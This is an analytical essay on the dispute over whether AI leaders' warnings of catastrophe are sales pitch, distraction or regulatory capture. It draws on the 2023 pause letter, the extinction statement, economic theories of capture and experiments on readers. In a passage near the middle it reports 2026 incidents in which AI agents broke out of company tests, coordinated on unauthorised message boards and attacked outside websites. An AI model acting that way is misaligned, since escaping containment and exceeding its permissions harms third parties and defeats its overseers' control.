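# Hype or real risk: the dispute over AI leaders' warnings of catastrophe since ChatGPT

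## What the warnings are accused of, and how the accusations can be tested

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in fluent prose. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how the chatbot became famous, reports that it reached 100 million users by February 2023, faster than any application before it. The underlying technology was several years old, as an AI researcher pointed out in The Conversation, and ChatGPT was more a product than a research breakthrough. It nevertheless made a handful of companies and their heads well known. Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, and Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. These companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at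 a given time.

Several of these people have said publicly that their own technology could cause a catastrophe. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023. Some of the dangers they describe come from misuse. A model might help a small group without the necessary expertise make a biological or chemical weapon, or might find and exploit software flaws fast enough to disable hospitals, banks or power grids. The other danger is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Existential risk is a narrower term than catastrophe, covering only the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. A cyberattack that shut down a country's banks would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. People on both sides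 of the dispute often treat the two terms as interchangeable.

For years the claim that AI could end humanity circulated mainly among AI researchers and on a few internet forums. Fortune (2026) argued that by September 2026 politicians could safely make it too, and cited Senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz as evidence. But the people who give the warnings also sell AI, and critics have made three accusations on that basis. The sales-pitch charge is that warnings of catastrophe advertise how powerful the product is. The distraction charge is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms AI already causes. The capture charge is that companies warn of danger to obtain rules that favour them over smaller rivals.

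### The sales pitch

A claim that a product could destroy civilisation also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Investors or corporate customers may discount the danger but still remember that the product is supposed to be powerful. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, described the extinction statement as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*.

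Lee Vinsel, a scholar of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for a related habit among critics. They take a company's inflated claim about its product and present it as bad instead of good, without checking whether it is true. The public then hears the claim from both the company and its critics. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word with the idea that Meta owns a kind of mind-control ray for selling things. Someone who denounces Meta for controlling minds has accepted Meta's boast to its investors. Vinsel was writing about outside critics, but in the AI dispute the company supplies both the boast and the alarm, sometimes in the same sentence. In February 2023, for example, Altman wrote that a successful transition to superintelligence was perhaps the "most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history".

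Long-range claims also help a seller because nobody can check them yet. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" to mean promises of civilisational change set so far ahead that they are almost impossible to verify now, while attention and investment continue to flow. The paper attacks the politics of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who made much the same complaint about predictions of doom. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) asks what observation would falsify those predictions. It also suggests that the motive might be vanity, recalling the remark "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin," which John von Neumann made about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb.

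Bareis defines hype as the staging and circulation of a value development that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". On that definition, calling a warning hype asserts that it is implausible without showing it, which is a weakness in much of this writing. To support the charge, critics need evidence about the danger itself, or evidence that the companies would talk the same way whether or not the danger existed.

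### Distraction

Baker's second complaint was that speculation about extinction distracts the public and regulators from harms AI already does, such as bias, surveillance, fraud, military use and job loss. A legislature has time for only a few bills on technology, and testimony about runaway machines leaves less time for testimony about a faulty benefits algorithm. Bareis borrows an earlier writer's phrase for this, "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have". Companies can comfortably discuss a future disaster because it has no victims yet and nobody can sue over it.

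Warnings can distract only if attention to one danger comes at the expense of the other. Public alarm about AI could just as well lead legislators to give more time and money to the whole subject, including bias and fraud. So the charge rests on an empirical claim about budgets, laws and news coverage. The speaker's motive hardly matters, because an honest warning could distract as much as a cynical one. Companies may also not be the only ones diverting attention. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises Vinsel's 2024 complaint that academic critics of technology deplore real injustices and then choose to study whichever emerging technology is in fashion.

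### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. Fortune (2023) described it more bluntly as wealthy companies designing rules that only they can meet. It noted that Altman opposed regulatory capture too, though he had recommended licences for AI systems above a certain capability.

The economic argument behind the charge goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that as a rule an industry acquires its own regulation and benefits from it, contrary to a common view at the time that governments regulate industries to protect the public. His reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry could ask the state for cash, but a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps them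 out. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. He cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938.

Voters put up with such barriers because each loses only a little and has little reason to study the matter, while a few producers gain a great deal and can organise easily. ProMarket (2021) traces this argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that the more compact group wins. The handful of frontier AI companies is a very compact group.

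Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added an account of the part that moral causes play. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He explained this using the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws out of conviction, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close for a day. The Baptists' conviction gives legislators a public reason to pass laws that the bootleggers profit from. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

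Andreessen applied the Baptists-and-bootleggers argument to AI in June 2023. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source competition. Much of that competition comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Andreessen argued that the bootleggers usually win, and cited as proof the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that were "too big to fail" grew larger. He wrote that the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even where the Baptists are right.

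Andreessen has an interest of his own. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that backs technology start-ups, which such barriers would hurt. Fortune (2023) reported that he repeated the argument on a podcast that the firm sponsored. He did concede that attacking motives is not enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

Rules can favour large companies even if nobody intends it, because many of the costs of compliance are fixed. Suppose that a safety law obliges every AI developer to spend $1 million a year on audits, lawyers and documentation, and that developers normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit. The law would take the entire profit of a company with $10 million in revenue, but only 1% of the profit of a company with $1 billion in revenue. Conversable Economist (2022), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor, gives real examples from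 Sam Peltzman's work. Large drug firms can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the expense of complying with Dodd-Frank led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman's point also applies to rules that do more good than harm.

The effect depends largely on how legislators write the law. A charge proportional to revenue would give neither of the two companies an advantage over the other. An exemption can give the smaller one the advantage, and several AI laws and bills contain one. Their duties apply only above a compute threshold, which is a set amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A start-up that trains below the threshold avoids duties that its largest competitors must meet. Stigler himself noticed that small firms can benefit from politics. Under the American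 oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%, and he thought this kind of advantage for small firms was typical of industries with many firms.

Stigler's theory also applies less broadly than it first seemed to. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, observe that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that businesses persistently fight costly rules and often lose, which would be surprising if they controlled the regulators. They also question his statistics. Stigler found that American states with shorter railway hauls, where trucks competed hardest with trains, set stricter weight limits on trucks, and he attributed this to the railways' influence. But sparsely populated states have longer hauls and also face less danger from heavy trucks, so a regulator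 who cared only about public safety would have produced the same pattern. Above all, Stigler assumed that what helps an industry harms the public, although one rule can benefit both. Proof that a large AI company would profit from a licensing law therefore doesn't establish that the law is bad.

### How much an interested witness is worth

A smoke alarm salesman who says that houses burn down is telling the truth, and his interest in the sale does not change how often they burn. But a listener should learn less from hearing him say so, since he would probably say it anyway.

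An example with invented numbers illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a listener puts the chance that AI poses a catastrophic danger at 10%. An AI company would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not, because fear helps sell the product in either case. Among 1,000 possible worlds, 100 are dangerous, and the company warns in 80 of them. It also warns in 540 of the 900 safe worlds. Of the 620 worlds with a warning, 80 are dangerous, so hearing the warning raises the listener's estimate from 10% to about 13%.

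Now suppose the warning comes from someone who loses by giving it, such as an employee who gives up valuable shares. This person would warn with probability 0.4 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The warning comes in 40 of the dangerous worlds and 45 of the safe ones, so the estimate rises to 40 out of 85, or about 47%. Economists call this a costly signal, meaning a statement or act that carries more weight because the person making it loses by it. The employee is only half as likely as the company to speak up about a real danger, but the employee's warning is much stronger evidence because its strength depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 8 for the employee and about 1.3 for the company.

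The same arithmetic limits what an accusation of salesmanship can show. If the company is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, its warning leaves the listener's estimate at 10%. To lower the estimate below 10%, a critic would have to show that companies are more likely to warn when the danger is absent, perhaps because they conceal real dangers and advertise imaginary ones. That is a much more serious accusation than salesmanship, and it would need its own evidence.

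The number of signatures on a warning matters less than it seems to. With the probabilities given above, the estimate would reach about 32% if five companies each decided independently to warn. But companies that seek money from the same investors and hire from the same small pool of researchers do not decide independently. If all five always made the same decision, their warnings would count as one and the estimate would stay at 13%.

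### What the charges predict

Motives are hard to observe, so the practical approach is to ask what behavior outsiders could expect to see if each accusation were true.

| If the explanation is | Lobbying | Experts outside the companies | Costs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch | The company warns in public and resists binding rules that would slow its sales | People with nothing to sell see little danger | None that hurt revenue; any delay is short and well publicised |
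| Distraction | The company welcomes rules for future systems and fights rules on present harms | Researchers who study present harms lose attention and funds as the warnings spread | Money for research on distant risks, little for people whom AI has already harmed |
| Capture | The company asks for licences and other fixed costs, and opposes exemptions for small rivals | Independent experts find the rules heavier than the danger requires | Only costs that weigh more on rivals |
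| Sincere belief | The company backs rules that bind it at least as tightly as its rivals | No prediction: their agreement bears on whether the danger is real | Lost sales, postponed products, scrutiny by outsiders |

The sales-pitch charge and the capture charge imply different lobbying. A company that only wants to advertise has every reason to oppose a strict law, while one that wants a barrier to competitors has reason to support it. Critics often make both charges at once, which is consistent only if the law would cost the company little. Whether the capture charge fits a company that lobbies for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, depends on what would replace the state laws. A company that asks Congress to replace them with demanding federal licences may be seeking a barrier. If it asks Congress to set them aside and put nothing in their place, it wants less regulation,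 and the capture charge does not fit.

The column on experts depends on who counts as an outsider. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement. According to Popular Science, he told The New York Times that people wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers", when many others would voice such concerns in private. Andreessen wrote in June 2023 that professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that their statements should be weighed accordingly. His rule is fair if it applies to everyone. A salary from a safety charity, shares in an AI company and a stake in its smaller competitors are all reasons to give testimony less weight, but none of them determines whether the warnings are right.

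A critic quoted by Moneywise proposed a severe test, saying that a company that believed it could destroy civilisation would stop creating more technology until safety was assured. Andreessen gave similar advice: "watch their actions, not their words." The companies usually answer that if one of them stopped alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. That answer is coherent, but it also lets a company do whatever it already wanted to do, so it deserves little credit by itself. Smaller sacrifices are more informative, such as withholding a finished model from sale, supporting a law that the company's investors dislike, or admitting an embedded evaluator (an outside tester with access comparable to an employee's). Outsiders can at least estimate what a company loses by each of these, though publicity may make up for some of the loss.

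Sacrifice is good evidence that a warning is sincere but weaker evidence that it is true, because sincere people can be wrong. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* traces much of the fear of AI to one web forum, LessWrong, whose members had spent years on the subject. The article adds that this origin does not make them wrong, though it is a reason for scepticism. If shared conviction made the employee in the illustration likely to speak out with probability 0.2 even in a safe world, instead of 0.05, the warning would raise the estimate to about 18% rather than 47%. Only evidence about the systems themselves, such as tests and incidents that others can examine, can show whether a sincere warning is correct.

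Motives can also be mixed. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* grants that the people who warn may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but argues that others exploit them. This fits Yandle's account, with the believers and the profiteers as different people. In an AI company, the same person may be both. A chief executive can believe in the danger, own a large part of the company and think that strict rules would be good for both the world and the share price. When belief and profit both favor the same act, outsiders can't tell which of them motivated it. They can learn more when the two conflict, as when a law would bind the company but not its rivals, or when a model is ready to sell but the company's own tests indicate that it is dangerous.

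## The pause letter of March 2023 and the charge of distraction

OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers train a model by fitting it to vast quantities of text and other data before they release it. The institute wanted all the main developers to pause publicly and verifiably, and governments to impose a pause if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared, independently audited safety rules that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

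The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue, and products already on the market could stay there. OpenAI could therefore have kept selling GPT-4 throughout the pause. The letter gave no way to measure a model's power, and Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

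The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and its page for the letter later showed 31,810. These totals are weak evidence of support, because early on anyone could sign in anyone's name. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* relayed a report of false signatures for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The institute then began to verify new names. Its list of more than 100 prominent signatories is more useful. Most are university professors, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The list also includes three researchers at DeepMind but nobody from OpenAI.

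Elon Musk, who started xAI in the same year, also signed the letter. His foundation had given the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, which made it the institute's largest listed donor. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that a halt at the level of GPT-4 would stop OpenAI and give everyone else time to catch up, including companies that employed some of the signatories. This explains Musk's signature well enough, and perhaps that of Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. It does little to explain why the professors signed, since most of them had no competing model. The charge that the warnings were a sales pitch fits even less well, since the signatories asked companies to stop making their next product.

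No laboratory paused. AI companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure, according to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. When Altman and Hassabis signed the one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May, Goudarzi (2023) called it "yet another warning".

### The reply from researchers whom the letter cited

The first work in the letter's notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell about the harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The title compares such a model to a parrot because it strings likely words together without understanding them. The four authors did not welcome the citation, and on 31 March, which by their account was three days after the letter became public, they published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

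In DAIR (2023), they accused the Future of Life Institute of steering the discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, producing a flood of synthetic text and images that reproduces old prejudices, and concentrating power in a few hands. They attributed the institute's priorities to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now, and called it a dangerous ideology. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as gig workers, artists, and the workers who develop trauma from filtering the output of these systems.

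In the reply, the authors also argued that describing a program as if it had a mind encourages people to trust its answers and to blame the machine for what its builders did. This could happen even if nobody lost interest in present harms. A newspaper might cover a biased hiring program at length and still write as if the program had chosen to discriminate, which would shift blame away from the company that sold it.

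The four authors wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, which is an overstatement. The letter asked whether machines should fill information channels with propaganda and automate away jobs. It also called for legal liability for harm caused by AI and for watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, which the four authors acknowledged they had proposed themselves. But it did not mention the moderators or the artists, and its main remedy applied only to models that did not exist yet. In October 2023 the institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published another open letter calling for three American policies to address both current and future harms.

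Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. She said that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". She worked in the industry herself, as chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, which distributes AI models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a similar charge that week in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They matched each of the letter's fears with a problem they considered more real. They worried more about people relying on inaccurate tools than about a deluge of deliberate propaganda, and more about companies gaining power over workers than about the end of work. They also thought security flaws in products built on language models were more urgent than a machine escaping human control.

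### Disagreeing with the forecast instead of the forecaster

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes the catastrophic forecasts without accusing anyone of bad faith. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They distinguish between inventing a new AI method, developing useful products, and adoption by ordinary organisations. Adoption is slow because a hospital or a bank has to reorganise its work around a new tool, and because people demand more evidence before trusting a machine where mistakes are dangerous. A sudden jump in a model's test scores therefore doesn't produce an equally sudden jump in its effect on the world.

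They also argue that an AI system's power depends on how much access people give it. Organisations can limit a system's permissions, monitor it and audit it, as they do with other dangerous equipment. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them, over restrictions on who may build powerful models. On this view, a chief executive who predicts catastrophe could be sincere but misunderstand how technology spreads.

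A claim of this kind is easier to test against events than an argument about motives. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* surveys the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of company tests and attacked outside websites. In the largest, some 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages on boards they had built without permission, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. After this, it is hard to maintain that loss of control is a fantasy. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is easier to defend than DAIR's wording, because they can reply that the companies isolated the agents badly and that better isolation is a familiar kind of security work. But their position requires companies to do that work reliably, and several did not.

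### The charge in September 2026

The charge returned in September 2026, as AI executives and researchers were calling for slower development. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept on 14 September, Lennard (2026) argued that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption diverts attention from data centres and "AI war machines" while technology executives grow extremely rich. The DAIR statement of 2023 had responded to an outside organisation and mostly academic signatories, and had put exploited labour and synthetic media at the top of its list of harms. Lennard was writing about the heads of the companies, and named weapons and data centres as the neglected harms.

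Two weeks later, in another Intercept article, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) accused the technology world of being too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one that had arisen between two nuclear powers. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* makes the military argument at greater length, mainly contending that speculation about disobedient AI helps people avoid thinking about AI that does what it is told. It relies on a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that the Israeli army used a tool called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza. According to Abraham, the army used another automated system to detect when those people had entered their family homes, and then bombed them there.

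This is a stronger example for the critics than biased software. Better methods of testing and auditing AI might catch both a biased model and one that doesn't follow instructions, so work on one danger can help with the other. But research on keeping AI under human control would not have prevented what Abraham described, because by his account the system did what officers wanted.

In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Emily Bender makes a related complaint about how the press decides who counts as an expert on AI. She says journalists react with amazement to whatever the people who build the technology predict, while critics are ignored or cast only as sceptics. Prospect gives the example of a BBC interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. When he called an estimate of more than a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade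 "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

### An experiment on readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the distraction charge directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. One group saw headlines warning that AI could bring catastrophe. Other groups read about harm it already does, including discrimination and misinformation, or about its possible benefits. If talk of catastrophe distracts people, the group that read the catastrophic headlines should have shown less concern about present harms than the others.

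University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that headlines about existential threats made people more afraid of those threats but did not distract them from present problems. People remained much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and job losses, than about extinction. Emma Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically draw attention away from present ones. Fabrizio Gilardi added that public debate should not be "either-or".

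The experiment is good evidence here because the researchers controlled what people read. A survey asking about both kinds of risk could not separate the effect of the warnings from the many other reasons people worry about AI. The result therefore counts heavily against the simplest version of the charge, that a frightening story about the future makes readers forget about present problems. It is also compatible with widespread fear of extinction. The Nation cites the data scientist David Shor's finding that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and many of those voters presumably also worry about their jobs.

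But the critics were mostly writing about institutions. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about bias, but legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money. The experiment also tested headlines read in a single session, while the critics were concerned with years of coverage. And it measured concern, so it did not test the DAIR authors' complaint that talk of digital minds changes whom people blame.

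### The argument taken apart

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the distraction argument precisely enough to check each step. They collected versions of it from the media, including an editorial in the journal Nature, and gave the combined argument two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

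1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate self-regulation.
3. It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

The second premise is that if these effects occur, the discussion distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Swoboda and colleagues question both, asking of each effect whether it occurs, whether discussion of existential risk causes it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

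They agree that investment rose. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, since it could have attracted investors and frightened the public at the same time. They also point out that the tobacco and energy industries dominated debates about their own regulation by playing risks down. On this view, technology executives are prominent because they are wealthy, and would be prominent whatever they talked about. The comparison helps the companies less than it seems to, though, because critics accuse them of doing much what tobacco companies did, by playing down the harm they do now and emphasising a danger years away.

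There is little evidence for or against the third effect. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called historically inaccurate and biased pictures from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024 and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will respond to a present harm once it becomes a public embarrassment, but it is little evidence of which risks the company's representatives raise with legislators. Swoboda and colleagues have a better case on the fourth effect. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the distraction charge were right.

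They concede that some trade-offs are real. Someone concerned about bias might want developers to spend their effort on removing prejudiced and toxic material from training data, while someone concerned about extinction might think that useless. They call the claims of distraction "largely unsupported" because they found no good evidence that discussion of existential risk causes the four effects, not because they found good evidence that it does not. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the institute that wrote the pause letter.

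### Laws, grants and search traffic

Much of their evidence on attention and money comes from an informal analysis that a writer on AI governance posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023. Concern about existential risk is common in the effective altruism movement, and the writer disclosed being closer to that camp than to people who focus on present harms. The analysis is still valuable because almost no one else who had argued about distraction had offered data.

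Government action gave the critics some reassurance. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, the main American policy to follow the spring's warnings, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, had complained that same month that emphasis on hypothetical dangers diverts resources and legislative attention. She called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

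The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023, however, is evidence for the charge of distraction. Of its four round tables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept a similar explanation, comparing the summit to climate conferences that leave local air pollution to others. This defence is reasonable, but the summit had a limited number of sessions and gave most of them to existential risk, as the critics would have expected.

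Grants to critics of the industry grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it awarded $1.33 million over three, raising the yearly average from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations often take many months to approve a grant, so the August awards may reflect priorities set before the alarm about AI. Nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the pause letter.

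The analysis also used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much each series normally varies) in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and an equal fall in searches for copyright. For most subjects, the estimate was too close to zero to show whether interest rose or fell. The estimates deserve little weight because the method assumes that no hidden cause moves two of the series together, which the writer admitted is false.

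In the simple before-and-after comparison, searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation after the warnings of spring 2023, while searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by the same amount. The fall is relevant to the 2026 version of the charge, in which Lennard and The Nation say the public neglects military AI. But the statistical model showed no clear link between the fall and interest in existential risk, so something else may have caused it. The figures also end nearly three years before either article appeared.

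None of this settles how institutions divide their attention, and even good counts could support both sides. Suppose a legislature holds ten hearings on AI in one year, eight of them about present harms, and thirty the next year, twelve of them about present harms. Hearings on present harms have increased by half, but their share has fallen from 80% to 40%. A defender of the warnings would cite the increase, and a critic would cite the smaller share. To decide between them, a researcher would have to estimate how many hearings on present harms the legislature would have held without the warnings, perhaps by comparing it with similar legislatures where few people talked about extinction. The same problem arises with research budgets and newspaper space.

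Even if the warnings were proven to draw attention away from other problems, that would not by itself be a mistake. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher quoted in The Nation, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. If he is right, it would be sensible for a legislature to move half its AI hearings to that subject. But if the chance is negligible, the hearings are a waste even when they displace nothing. Whether the warnings distract from something more important therefore depends mainly on how likely the catastrophe is, which Narayanan and Kapoor chose to argue about in 2025.

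## The extinction statement of May 2023 and the charge of salesmanship

On 30 May 2023, about ten weeks after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might overcome this. CNN (2023) reported that David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement.

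The statement was much less demanding than the pause letter. Signing it did not commit anyone to stop training a model, support a law or say how likely extinction was, so someone who put the chance at 1% could sign as easily as someone who put it at 50%.

Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. The organisers confirmed each one by email or personal contact, so false names, which had embarrassed the pause letter, were less of a problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the best-known signatories. The executives included Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and senior people at Microsoft and Google. The academics included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors at Chinese universities. Specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear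 technology also signed, as did a former president of Estonia. Some of the scientists, such as Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, worked for the AI companies, which blurred the line between scientists and executives.

Some absences matter as much to the dispute as the signatures. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had not signed either. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, its partner in generative AI.

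### The charge as critics made it

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had made the charge against Altman in March, writing that "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI "serves your marketing strategy". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated his argument on the day the statement appeared. It also reported that the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz had called the Center for AI Safety's funding opaque and speculated about a link between the campaign and the executives' calls for regulation. The centre did not immediately answer the newspaper's question about its funding, so it remained unclear who had paid and why.

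*Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023), which The Atlantic also ran under the headline "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy", gave the most detailed version of the charge that week. Emily Bender told Wong that talk of extinction makes the product seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity". Wong called such talk a tacit advertisement, because anyone who believes it would be a fool not to invest. He said the companies also benefit because an executive who has begged for regulation is harder to blame when something goes wrong. He compared this with how Facebook, tobacco companies and oil companies had handled their crises.

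Wong's best evidence is two statements Altman made in the same month. In mid-May Altman told a Senate panel that government intervention would be critical. Days later he told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if the European Union's new AI rules were too strict. After a backlash he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. If a company's warnings were a sales pitch, one would expect it to warn in public and then resist a binding law. But someone can believe in a distant catastrophe and also think a particular European law is badly designed, so the episode supports the charge of salesmanship without proving it.

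Other parts of Wong's article have aged less well. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the extinction scenario a "ghost story" and said the newer models had more data and parameters but worked in fundamentally the same way. Wong himself wrote that there was no reason to think anything Microsoft or Google offered would end civilisation. Two years later, the subtitle of Wong's (2025) Atlantic article, *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, called the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss".

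Undark published an argument that the charge also applies to the professors who signed, even though they had no chatbot to sell. By this argument, convincing the public that AI could end humanity is an effective way for AI scientists to show that their work is important, which brings grants and students. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist quoted in Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), more rudely called the statement a "'look at me' by software people". The charge becomes hard to test when it is widened this far, because researchers in almost every field, including those who study algorithmic bias, gain if the public thinks their subject matters.

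In a later version of the charge, the warnings are a way to avoid regulation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), an article for the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, begins in December 1953, when American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to ask for more evidence. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do something new by drawing attention to potential dangers so large that current ones look small, whereas the nuclear industry always minimised its risks.

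He supports this by comparing official documents. An American government paper of 2016 and a European Commission paper of 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that the companies had drawn up in the United States. The statement had reached a powerful politician quickly, but ChatGPT's release between the 2021 paper and her speech could also explain the officials' new worry.

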